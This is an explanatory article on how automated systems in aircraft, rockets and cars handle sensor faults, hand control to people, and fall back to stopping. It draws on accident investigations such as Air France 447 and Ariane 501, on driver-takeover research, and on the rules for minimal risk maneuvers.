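The permanent fix, described in the ATSB's record of the safety issue (2011), removed the 1.2-second memory. The computers still average angles 1 and 2, but they check the three angles against each other in additional ways. They also monitor each angle for oscillation, and reject the unit for the rest of the flight if they find a problem. The new algorithm takes repeated spikes into account, whereas the old one treated each spike separately and kept using the unit as long as no single spike lasted a full second.

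Airbus also reviewed how the A330 and A340 handled other data and found similar but less serious weaknesses. These mattered only when one data unit was already out of action. The original flaw had caused one known accident in more than 28 million flight hours, which was within the certification limit for a hazard of this severity.

### An accelerometer that had already failed

The A330's computers kept no lasting record of a brief spike. The data unit on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had detected a failed sensor years earlier but later used its readings.

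On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth on its way to Kuala Lumpur. As it passed 38,000 feet, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), a low-airspeed advisory appeared and the slip indicator swung fully to the right. The nose then pitched up. The crew disconnected the autopilot and stabilized the aircraft, according to an emergency directive from the American aviation regulator quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*. Before they stabilized it, the aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, setting off the device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. The crew returned to Perth and landed.

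Much of the 777's redundancy is inside a single data unit with six accelerometers, which measure changes in motion. When one failed in 2001, the unit excluded it and used the other five, as its designers intended. When a second failed during the 2005 flight, the unit should have excluded that one too and used the remaining four, but the software began using the one that had failed in 2001.

In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway analyse the case and quote the ATSB's finding that a software anomaly let through data from "a known faulty accelerometer". The anomaly had been there since the original version, but testing had not revealed it. Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* attributes the failure to detect it to a certification standard under which the tests covered only what the specification required.

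The 777 and A330 flaws each required two faults in a particular order, so testing one fault at a time would not have revealed them. On the 777 the faults were four years apart, and the software had to keep excluding the failed sensor for that long, through every restart. The unit handled the first failure so well that the aircraft could keep flying with it, and the flaw appeared only after the second failure.

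The flight computers also had a protective function that picks the middle of several values. Defense Daily reports that Boeing had kept it mainly because that was easier than removing it, and calls this lucky. The decision is a reason not to remove a simple check just because a more sophisticated system seems to have made it unnecessary.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, took off without a crew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

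The rocket had two identical inertial reference units to track its position and motion, one in use and the other on standby. Both ran software inherited from Ariane 4. The software converted a number linked to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large. The conversion had no protection against this and caused an error.

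The prescribed response to such an error was to shut down the unit's processor. That makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the standby unit is then almost certainly healthy. But here the fault was in the software, and the standby unit was running the same program on the same motion data. BTW Media says in its summary of the inquiry that the two units shut down about one data cycle apart. The rocket then had no guidance. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996), the engine nozzles swivelled to their extreme positions and turned the rocket so sharply that it began to break apart, which correctly triggered its self-destruct system.

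Neither unit was broken. The conversion belonged to a function that aligned the units before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The units could have discarded the number and kept supplying good guidance data. Instead, the routine treated a design error as a broken part. Because both units had the same error, the routine shut down the backup too, in a common-cause failure.

A realistic test could have found the problem without anyone imagining an unusual sequence of faults, because an ordinary Ariane 5 launch was enough to cause it. But according to BTW Media, the specification for the guidance units left out the new rocket's trajectory, and the full-system tests replaced the real units with simulated outputs. The engineers were therefore testing how the rest of the rocket responded to good guidance data, not whether the units could supply it.

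### How the 737 MAX differs

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, as on Qantas 72, a false angle of attack made software push the nose down. The MAX software, MCAS, was a routine for rare high angles of attack, such as those in a steep turn near a stall. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor read far too high during an ordinary climb after takeoff. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, although neither aircraft was near a stall when it first activated, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The stall protection on Qantas 72 also activated falsely, but only after the routine for a faulty sensor had misfired. MCAS had no such routine, since it never compared the two sensors. Boeing therefore mostly changed what triggers MCAS. It now compares both sensors and stays off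 if they disagree, and it can push the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high. The A330 already compared three sensors, so Airbus had to change what the computers did after they found a disagreement.

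## What happens when the fallback is to hand control to a person?

When an aircraft's computers can't determine which sensors are accurate, they often disconnect the autopilot and hand control to the pilots. People are an attractive fallback because they can handle situations the software wasn't written for. But the automation stops because its inputs have become unreliable, so the pilots take over when their information is least reliable, and often after hours with little to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for taking over when it stops.

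### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres), in cloud over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, ice crystals then probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, from which the computers calculate airspeed. The crystals had entered the tubes faster than the heaters could melt them. Such a blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

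The A330's flight control computers use the median of three readings for airspeed, as they do for most values. If they have already rejected one airspeed reading and the other two disagree, they reject those as well. They also revert to a simpler control mode if the median suddenly falls by more than 30 knots, because such a fall suggests that several probes are blocked. The computers worked as intended. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power, and the controls reverted to what Airbus calls alternate law.

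In alternate law, the A330 loses its automatic stall protection and keeps only a stall warning. The stick also moves the roll controls directly, while pitch control feels much as before. On Qantas 72, switching to a simpler mode reduced the danger because the stall protection was reacting to a false angle-of-attack reading. Air France 447 did need the protection, because it stalled less than a minute after losing it.

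| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up | 35,000 ft |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly | climbing |
| 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds | climbing |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers | about 37,000 ft |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | about 37,500 ft |
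| about 61 | All three displayed speeds agree again | near the peak of about 38,000 ft |
| about 97 | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops seconds later | about 35,000 ft, falling |
| about 132 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the warning returns | below 31,500 ft, falling |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea | 0 |

The aircraft rolled to the right as the autopilot disconnected. The copilot responded by moving the stick rapidly from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and also pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed.

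The investigators simulated most of the first minute without any pilot input. The simulated aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. The crew therefore needed to do little more than make small corrections to keep the wings level until the airspeed readings returned.

They had no simple way of knowing this. The computers had a check designed to detect several blocked probes, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences: no autopilot, no autothrust, alternate law. The crew got no message that the airspeeds disagreed. The screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

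The flight director, which draws green crossbars on each pilot's main display to show which way to steer, added to the confusion. The crossbars vanished when the measured speeds differed and reappeared on their own whenever two speeds matched. By then the flight director had changed mode and was directing a climb, first at 6,000 feet per minute and later at 1,400. When the continuous stall warning began, the crossbars showed that the nose should go slightly higher, and the BEA thinks the copilot was probably following them.

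The copilot at the controls responded to the stall warning with full thrust and more nose-up input. Pilots typically learned to respond this way at low altitude, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation. Near 38,000 feet the engines have little thrust to spare, and only lowering the nose could have prevented the stall. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. At one point the copilot at the controls said he had the impression of speed, moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, as if the aircraft were flying too fast.

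### Why the stall warning fell silent

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which small vanes on the fuselage measure by turning into the airflow. The vanes need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading. To prevent false warnings, the designers had the computers treat the angle as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the warning cannot sound.

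Air France 447 was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still above the horizon. Its angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, so the air struck the speed probes from well below and the measured speeds dropped under 60 knots. At those readings the stall warning stopped, even though the stall had become worse.

Lowering the nose then reduced the angle of attack, and the measured speeds rose above 60 knots. This made the angle-of-attack readings valid again, so the stall warning came back. Raising the nose silenced it. The BEA found that on at least two occasions the copilot reacted to the warning by pulling back, and the warning stopped. To a pilot going by the aircraft's responses, lowering the nose appeared to cause the problem and raising it to fix it, although lowering it was the correct action.

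This flaw didn't cause the stall. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped, and the investigators doubted that anyone could still have recovered the aircraft by then. The flaw mattered most to the captain, who walked in as the warning was becoming intermittent and had to work out what was wrong from what he could see and hear.

The ice also weakened the warning at the start, when it could have helped more. The angle that sets off the warning depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. With all the probes blocked, the computers calculated far too low a speed and raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. As a result, the first two warnings lasted less than a second each, when the first should have lasted about five seconds. One of the copilots asked what the sound was. This was a common-cause failure, because the ice that triggered the handover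 also disabled part of the warning system that the pilots needed once they had control.

### What earlier incidents had shown

Other crews had been through the same handover. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew later re-engaged it. Apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude.

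Airbus and Air France had a procedure for this situation. Pilots were supposed to know its first steps by heart, which were to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and set a fixed pitch and thrust. Those settings keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. The investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews had taken these steps. Four crews had not recognised that the speeds were unreliable. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and most crews who heard it in such incidents thought it did not fit the situation.

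Another case, on a TAM A330 in November 2003, looks like a milder version of the accident. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 incidents of this kind to Airbus, nine of them in 2008. Airbus concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. It kept the failure classified as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", on the grounds that crews were trained in the procedure. In March 2009, Europe's aviation safety agency agreed and decided not to make airlines replace the probes. Air France was replacing them anyway, and the first of its aircraft received the new model on 30 May, two days before the accident.

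Airbus, Air France and the regulators had concentrated on the probes. They had not noticed that crews weren't using the procedure, partly because the incidents ended well and pilots' reports often left out the details. The "major" rating therefore rested on an assumption that the available flight data contradicted.

### Did the crew fail, or was the handover badly designed?

It is easy to blame the crew. The aircraft was flyable, the speeds came back within about a minute, and the stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The crew needed to do very little, and 13 other crews had coped with similar situations.

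The investigators asked whether a different crew would have behaved the same way. They thought any crew would naturally have been surprised, and that others would probably have ignored the first short stall warnings too. They could explain the first abrupt pull on the stick by the shock of the disconnection and a lack of practice flying by hand at that altitude. They could not fully explain why the copilot kept pulling, but they suggested several possible reasons, including an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud and a complete preoccupation with keeping the wings level.

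His training had not prepared him for this. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but not at high altitude, and without the many messages that appeared on the real flight. They had practised stalls at low altitude, expecting the warning and already knowing the response. The BEA concluded that such training cannot reproduce the startle of a real failure or show how it affects two people working together.

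The 13 successful recoveries are weaker evidence that the handover is safe than they seem. If one crew in 20 lost control in such an event, 13 recoveries in a row would still happen about half the time. Those crews also recovered without the procedure that was supposed to make the handover safe, because they had ordinary flying skill and the fault was brief.

The crew's errors turned a recoverable situation into a fatal one, but the handover was also badly designed. The pilots were given control without being told what the computers had detected, and the handover depended on a diagnosis that crews had repeatedly failed to make. The first steps of the procedure didn't require an airspeed reading, so a computer with working attitude sensors could in principle have held the specified pitch and thrust while the pilots found out what was wrong.

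Some of the changes made the handover rarer. Later in 2009, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the Thales probes on A330s and A340s with another manufacturer's in at least two of the three positions. The BEA's 41 recommendations dealt more with what happens after a handover. It wanted pilots to practise manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, and simulator sessions to include real surprises. It asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which the A330 measured but didn't show directly to its pilots. It also argued that a crew should have to switch the flight director back on after it drops out. European rules have since required airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control.

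### Drivers who are meant to be watching

Pilots of an airliner at cruising altitude usually have minutes to recover, whereas the driver of a car may have a second or two. Most automated cars on sale have *partial automation*, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. The driver remains responsible throughout, so in theory no handover is needed.

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, relied on the same idea, with an employee at the wheel to supervise a more ambitious system. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking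 for one second.

Uber had built in this one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software would check the hazard, or the operator could take over. But the car didn't sound an alert until the second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down while a television show streamed on a phone, and braked only after the collision.

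The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A simple calculation that ignores brake lag suggests that firm braking from the start of that second, at 7 metres per second squared, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 16 mph. The delay had reduced false activations, but here it left a real emergency to a person who did not know about it. Uber later removed the delay.

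Tesla's Autopilot raised a similar question on public roads. In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs (Fortune, 2022). In the 16 crashes the agency examined, Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. Where video was available, the scene ahead had been visible for an average of eight seconds. An attentive driver would have had time to brake, but the disconnection came too late to help. The timing alone doesn't show that Autopilot switched off to keep crashes out of the statistics, as some people suspected, since a system may also disconnect because it has finally detected a situation it cannot handle. Under NHTSA's reporting rules, a crash counts if the automation was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds.

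Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger checks on drivers' attention. Weatherbed reports in *Tesla’s Autopilot is under investigation again following ‘recall’ software update* that, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the remedy worked.

The main 2026 investigation into Tesla's warnings concerns a newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies on cameras alone. Its software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. As with Air France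 447's first stall warnings, the system has to use the impaired sensors to determine whether a warning is needed. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved this case to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers more than three million cars, according to E&amp;E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. Electrek says these analyses typically take up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information. They covered, among other subjects, a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based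 on Electrek's reporting. If that description is right, Tesla made the handover signal easier to miss.

Hands-free systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, depend even more on the driver's attention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise system hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. In both cases a driver just ahead had swerved around the stopped car, so an attentive driver could have seen it with just enough time to react.

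A camera in the Ford monitored the driver's face for distraction, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, so the San Antonio driver could repeatedly look away while using the car's central screen. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, which probably mattered in Philadelphia. That driver was impaired and travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB found that BlueCruise contributed to the crash by letting her speed.

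Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. Airbus had concluded that its systems worked as designed in each of the 16 airspeed incidents. Both statements can be true even if the design requires too much of the person it relies on.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it has asked for federal standards on how well such systems must detect distraction. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States had no clear safety standards for hands-free systems in spring 2026. At the time, NHTSA, which can order recalls, had three BlueCruise investigations pending, Shepardson reported.

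### How long does a driver need?

With *conditional automation*, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car issues a signal called a *takeover request*. ArcaMax reports that Ford plans to launch such a system in 2028.

Under UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to automated lane keeping on motorways, a car that asks the driver to take over continues driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, it must intensify the warning within four seconds. It may not begin a minimal risk maneuver, typically a stop, until at least ten seconds after the request began. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation permits, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. During that time, the car must still deal with an imminent collision itself.

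This is a much better handover than the one on Air France 447, because the car keeps control until a person takes over. But it works only if the car can still drive. After a severe failure of the car or its driving system, the regulation allows the maneuver to begin at once. The driver is therefore more likely to get the full ten seconds when the car can detect a problem in advance, such as the end of the motorway, than when its sensors or computers have failed.

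Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the controls. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when there was no immediate danger. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The slowest drivers may have taken longer partly because nothing was urgent, but a designer has to plan for them and can learn little about them from the median.

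Urgency makes people react faster, but not necessarily better. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Steering well again also takes longer than taking hold of the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off. If that applies on real roads, a driver can take over within the ten-second allowance and still drive poorly for half a minute.

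*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies. People took longer to take over when they had a device in their hands or were looking at something other than the road, and less time if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. This practice effect is a reason to treat the laboratory figures as optimistic. Volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to happen within the hour, much as the Air France pilots knew what their training session would contain. A driver whose car has worked without trouble for a year doesn't expect to take over, and may be asleep. If the driver never responds, the car's only remaining fallback is to stop.

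## Is stopping a safe default for a driverless car?

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it usually stops when it can't continue. Stopping prevents most of the harm the car could do by hitting something, but it also makes the car an obstacle to moving traffic. How dangerous that is depends on where the car stops and how long it stays there.

### Four ways to stop

Kröger and Brettin note that ISO 23793-1 distinguishes stopping in lane from stopping on the shoulder. Designers can also have the car brake at once in a straight line, or continue slowly until it reaches a better place to stop.

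| Maneuver | What must still work | Where it is most dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at once in a straight line | Brakes and their power supply | In front of a close follower, on a bend, on a level crossing |
| Slow down and stop in lane | Brakes, steering, and enough sensing to follow the lane and see ahead | In a fast lane, in a tunnel, just past a bend or the brow of a hill |
| Pull over onto the shoulder | All of the above, plus sensing to the side and rear and a way to find a free stretch of shoulder | Where people are walking or working at the roadside, or emergency vehicles need the shoulder |
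| Continue slowly to a safer place | Nearly the whole driving system, possibly for several minutes | On a fast road, or when the fault is getting worse, as in a battery fire |

Stopping in a safer place requires more of the car's systems to work. A car that has lost its side sensors can still brake, but it can't tell whether the next lane is free. So the fault that triggers the fallback often prevents the best response.

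An ordinary stop is very dangerous in some places. A train may need more than a kilometre to stop, so almost any way of getting off a level crossing is better than a well-controlled stop on the rails. Many tunnels have no shoulder, and drivers coming in from daylight may see a stationary car late. The car also loses satellite positioning underground and may lose its radio link to remote staff. At a fire or a crash, a car that stops in the road can block a fire engine, but pulling over may take it in among the people working there.

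A designer can write exceptions for such places, but the car needs an accurate map or working cameras to recognise them. Cruise's robotaxi had a map that mislabelled the edge of the car's own lane.

The risk of stopping also depends on how hard the car brakes. Under the main European rules for driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared during a minimal risk maneuver, unless it has a severe failure. From 110 km/h, a car braking at that rate takes almost eight seconds and about 117 metres to stop. An attentive driver behind has a fair chance to react, but the car has to see and steer throughout. A British guide to remotely operated vehicles, quoted by Brettin and colleagues, warns that a straight-line stop will often carry more than a low risk.

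### Stay in the lane or pull over?

The choice depends partly on how long the car would stay in the lane. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car stops for 30 minutes in a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour, so 900 drivers have to avoid it. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one hits the car is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>900</sup>, or about 0.9 percent. Each minute in the lane adds about 0.03 percentage points.

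Pulling over avoids most of this risk, but the move itself could cause a collision. Suppose each passing vehicle is a tenth as likely to hit a car on the shoulder as one stopped in the lane. Half an hour on the shoulder then carries a risk of about 0.09 percent, so pulling over is safer as long as the move has less than about a 0.8 percent (1 in 125) chance of causing a collision.

| Traffic in the lane | Time until the car is gone | Risk of the move itself | Total risk if it stays in lane | Total risk if it pulls over |
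|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 vehicles an hour | 30 minutes | 0.01% (sensors working) | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,800 vehicles an hour | 30 minutes | 0.1% (sensors impaired) | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1,800 vehicles an hour | 30 minutes | 2% (side sensors failed) | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 60 vehicles an hour | 30 minutes | 0.1% (sensors impaired) | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 1,800 vehicles an hour | 2 minutes | 0.1% (sensors impaired) | 0.06% | 0.1% |

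A car with impaired sensors should pull over if it is on a busy road and help is half an hour away. It should stay where it is if the road is quiet or if someone can remove the car within two minutes. The fault is the same in all three cases, so a routine that chooses an action from the fault alone will sometimes choose wrongly. The car can estimate the traffic around it, but the company has to send it the expected arrival time of help.

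The calculation counts collisions but ignores their severity, and a car that hits a stationary one at motorway speed does far more damage than two cars scraping sides at 30 km/h. After a collision with a pedestrian, the harm from moving can be so severe that even a small chance of someone lying under the car should rule out moving. The 900 drivers also don't face equal risks. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, they are two seconds apart on average, so the first few get the least warning. Later drivers may meet a queue instead of the car, and the end of that queue may be around a bend.

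A fallback's safety also depends on how often the car uses it. Kröger and Brettin cite an earlier proposal by Gyllenhammar and colleagues to judge a stopped state by how often cars end up in it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. A fleet that made 1,000 stops a year like the one in the busy lane could expect about nine collisions. Halving the number of stops, or the time each one lasts, would prevent as many collisions as halving the danger of the position. A company can make its fallback safer without changing the maneuver by hiring more recovery crews to shorten the stops.

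### What the definition doesn't promise

SAE International's J3016, the standard that supplies much of the vocabulary for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a user or the driving system may bring the car to "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". This implies a comparison with driving on, so a stop can meet the definition and still be dangerous. If a car's steering is failing, for example, stopping just past a blind bend may well be less dangerous than continuing.

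Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition from a *safe state*, in which the car poses no unreasonable risk. A minimal risk condition need only be better than the alternatives, so it may exceed the level of risk accepted for a safe state.

J3016 also leaves out the worst failures, when the car has the fewest options left. Brettin and colleagues point out that the standard classes stopping in lane after some of these failures as "failure mitigation", which it treats as separate from reaching a minimal risk condition and outside its scope.

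In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith reports having pushed for four years to add a minimum standard for stops to the definition. Smith wrote this after Waymo's robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The argument rests on J3016's levels of automation, in which a level 3 system can count on a person to take over when it asks, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without one. Smith would call a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote assistance. If it simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3.

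Without a minimum standard, a car that can do little more than brake could pass as level 4. This can matter legally. For example, California's 2018 rules for testing cars with nobody inside required level 4 or 5.

Smith also regretted a plan to change the term "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition". The new name has since entered the draft of the UN regulation on automated driving systems. "Mitigated" is arguably more accurate, because the risk of stopping in a traffic lane is rarely minimal in the ordinary sense. But it sets a lower standard, since any reduction in risk mitigates it, whereas "minimal" at least suggests that the car should choose its best available option.

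A flexible definition makes sense because cars fail in different ways on different roads, and some roads have no shoulder for kilometres. The only firm expectation in the draft guidance for the UN regulation, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is that the car ends up fully stopped with the parking brake on. A strict minimum standard could also backfire, because a ban on every stop in a traffic lane would force a car with failing brakes to keep driving to look for a legal place to stop.

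These reasons are strongest for cars with severe faults. Waymo, as quoted by Smith, attributed the delays in San Francisco to a backlog of confirmation requests from its cars. Those cars were waiting for answers and had not broken down. A floor could apply fully to a car that still works but has reached the limits of its operational design domain, and become less strict as a car loses the ability to meet it. The European rules already do this for braking, by letting a car exceed 4 metres per second squared after a severe failure. Smith's comparison with a human driver would allow the same distinction, because human drivers also stop in traffic lanes when their engines die.

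### Getting moving again

Someone eventually has to decide what to do with the stopped car. Kröger and Brettin compare leaving it there, returning it to traffic, and having it drive to a better place with whatever still works.

If a car has stopped in a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it soon. But the radio link could drop halfway and leave the car somewhere worse, or the faulty car could swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers may also have adjusted to the stationary car and be confused when it starts to move. If the car is on the shoulder, it may be better to leave it there even after the original problem, such as heavy rain, has passed, because it would have to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic. On city streets, the operator usually has more time because speed differences are smaller and people are more used to stopped cars.

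Sometimes neither staying nor moving is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator must then choose one anyway, with possible legal consequences. Their comparison is a way to think through the decision, and its relative risks are illustrative.

European Union rules generally require the car to stay where it stopped until the cause of the stop has gone. However, an operator may ask the stationary car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, driving itself with its remaining abilities. At that speed, it covers 100 metres in a minute, which is enough to clear a junction or reach a lay-by. If the next motorway exit is two kilometres away, the trip would take 20 minutes, and creeping along a fast lane for that long is hardly safer than standing still.

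According to Kröger and Brettin, under German and Swiss rules the remote operator checks the maneuvers that the car proposes for its return to traffic and approves one. They add that in Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, only a driver who is physically there may move it. This removes the danger of losing the radio link during the move, but someone has to travel to the car while traffic keeps passing it.

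The car's software may also reject suggestions from remote staff. Smith speculated that during the San Francisco blackout, the software would have rejected anything they could suggest. Designers have to decide in advance whether the software or the remote operator has priority when the two conflict.

### Driving only where the car can stop

The decision is easier if the car never drives anywhere it can't stop acceptably. Brettin and colleagues develop this idea for remotely driven cars. Companies mostly choose where to offer remote driving by the quality of the mobile network. But a manufacturer doesn't control the radio masts or how many people are using them, and a second network connection makes an outage less likely but still possible.

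They propose assuming that the connection will sometimes fail and asking whether the car could then stop acceptably on its own. A dedicated onboard system would carry out the minimal risk maneuver, and remote driving would be allowed only where that system works. In their construction-site example, a remote driver could steer the car through only if the dedicated system could bring it to an adequate stop anywhere along the way. The system wouldn't need to drive the car through the site. This departs from ISO 23793-1, which treats the maneuver as a function of the automated driving system itself.

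The proposal relies on a capability that engineers can test instead of an unbroken connection, which nobody can guarantee. But the dedicated system needs to perceive its surroundings, an ability that is hard to verify, and it may share cameras, brakes or power with the system it backs up. Brettin and colleagues demonstrate the concept on an example, so its performance on real roads is still unknown.

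They also discuss simpler measures by other researchers. In the "free corridor" method, a remotely driven car keeps enough clear road ahead to brake in if the connection drops. This prevents a collision with whatever is in front of the car, but not with the truck behind it. Another proposal is to plan routes with good reception and slow the car when the network performs poorly.

Kröger and Brettin suggest a similar limit for driverless cars. They argue that a car should stay out of any area where a minimal risk maneuver would end in an unacceptable state, even if it can handle ordinary driving there. A car that can only stop in its own lane might then have to avoid long tunnels and many motorways.

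Applying a minimum standard to the choice of route would be a serious commercial restriction, but it answers the main objection to such a standard, which is that the car may be unable to meet it once something has failed. The car would choose its route while everything still works, so it could meet the standard then.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 is the oldest of the current international rules. It normally gives the driver of an automated lane-keeping car at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins a minimal risk maneuver. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The original version limited cars to 60 km/h, according to the text published by MarkLines, an automotive information service. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk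 maneuvers (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). To get approval, a manufacturer must pass track tests and submit its safety documentation for assessment.

California relies more on manufacturers' own assurances. Since 2012, its Vehicle Code has required that a car be able to stop completely if the operator doesn't take over after a failure. The state's 2018 regulations defined a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition", which is a stronger definition than the one in J3016. Manufacturers certified that their cars met the requirements and submitted their own test results, and the state didn't conduct a driving test. The Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a broad revision of these regulations in April 2025, so the current wording may differ.

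UN Regulation 185, the new regulation on automated driving systems, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A vote in June 2026 approved the text. On 30 July, the United Nations sent it to the member countries for a six-month objection period (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Manufacturers will have to have their safety management audited and show that their simulations are credible (UN News, 2026).

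The draft rules left partly open where a car should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach its stopped state, but not one that reached it in an unsafe location. The draft also did not define an unsafe location. On SAE's reading, a car that stopped on a level crossing would not count as a failed fallback. If that reading still holds for the final text, regulators could miss the most dangerous stops.

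SAE also proposed guidance under which a car that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). That would be close to the minimum Smith wants, though "aim" is a loose requirement. GlobalAutoRegs records that the experts recommended leaving out an explanation of how fallbacks should differ between systems that can call on a person in the car and systems that can't, because the drafting group had not fully explored the question.

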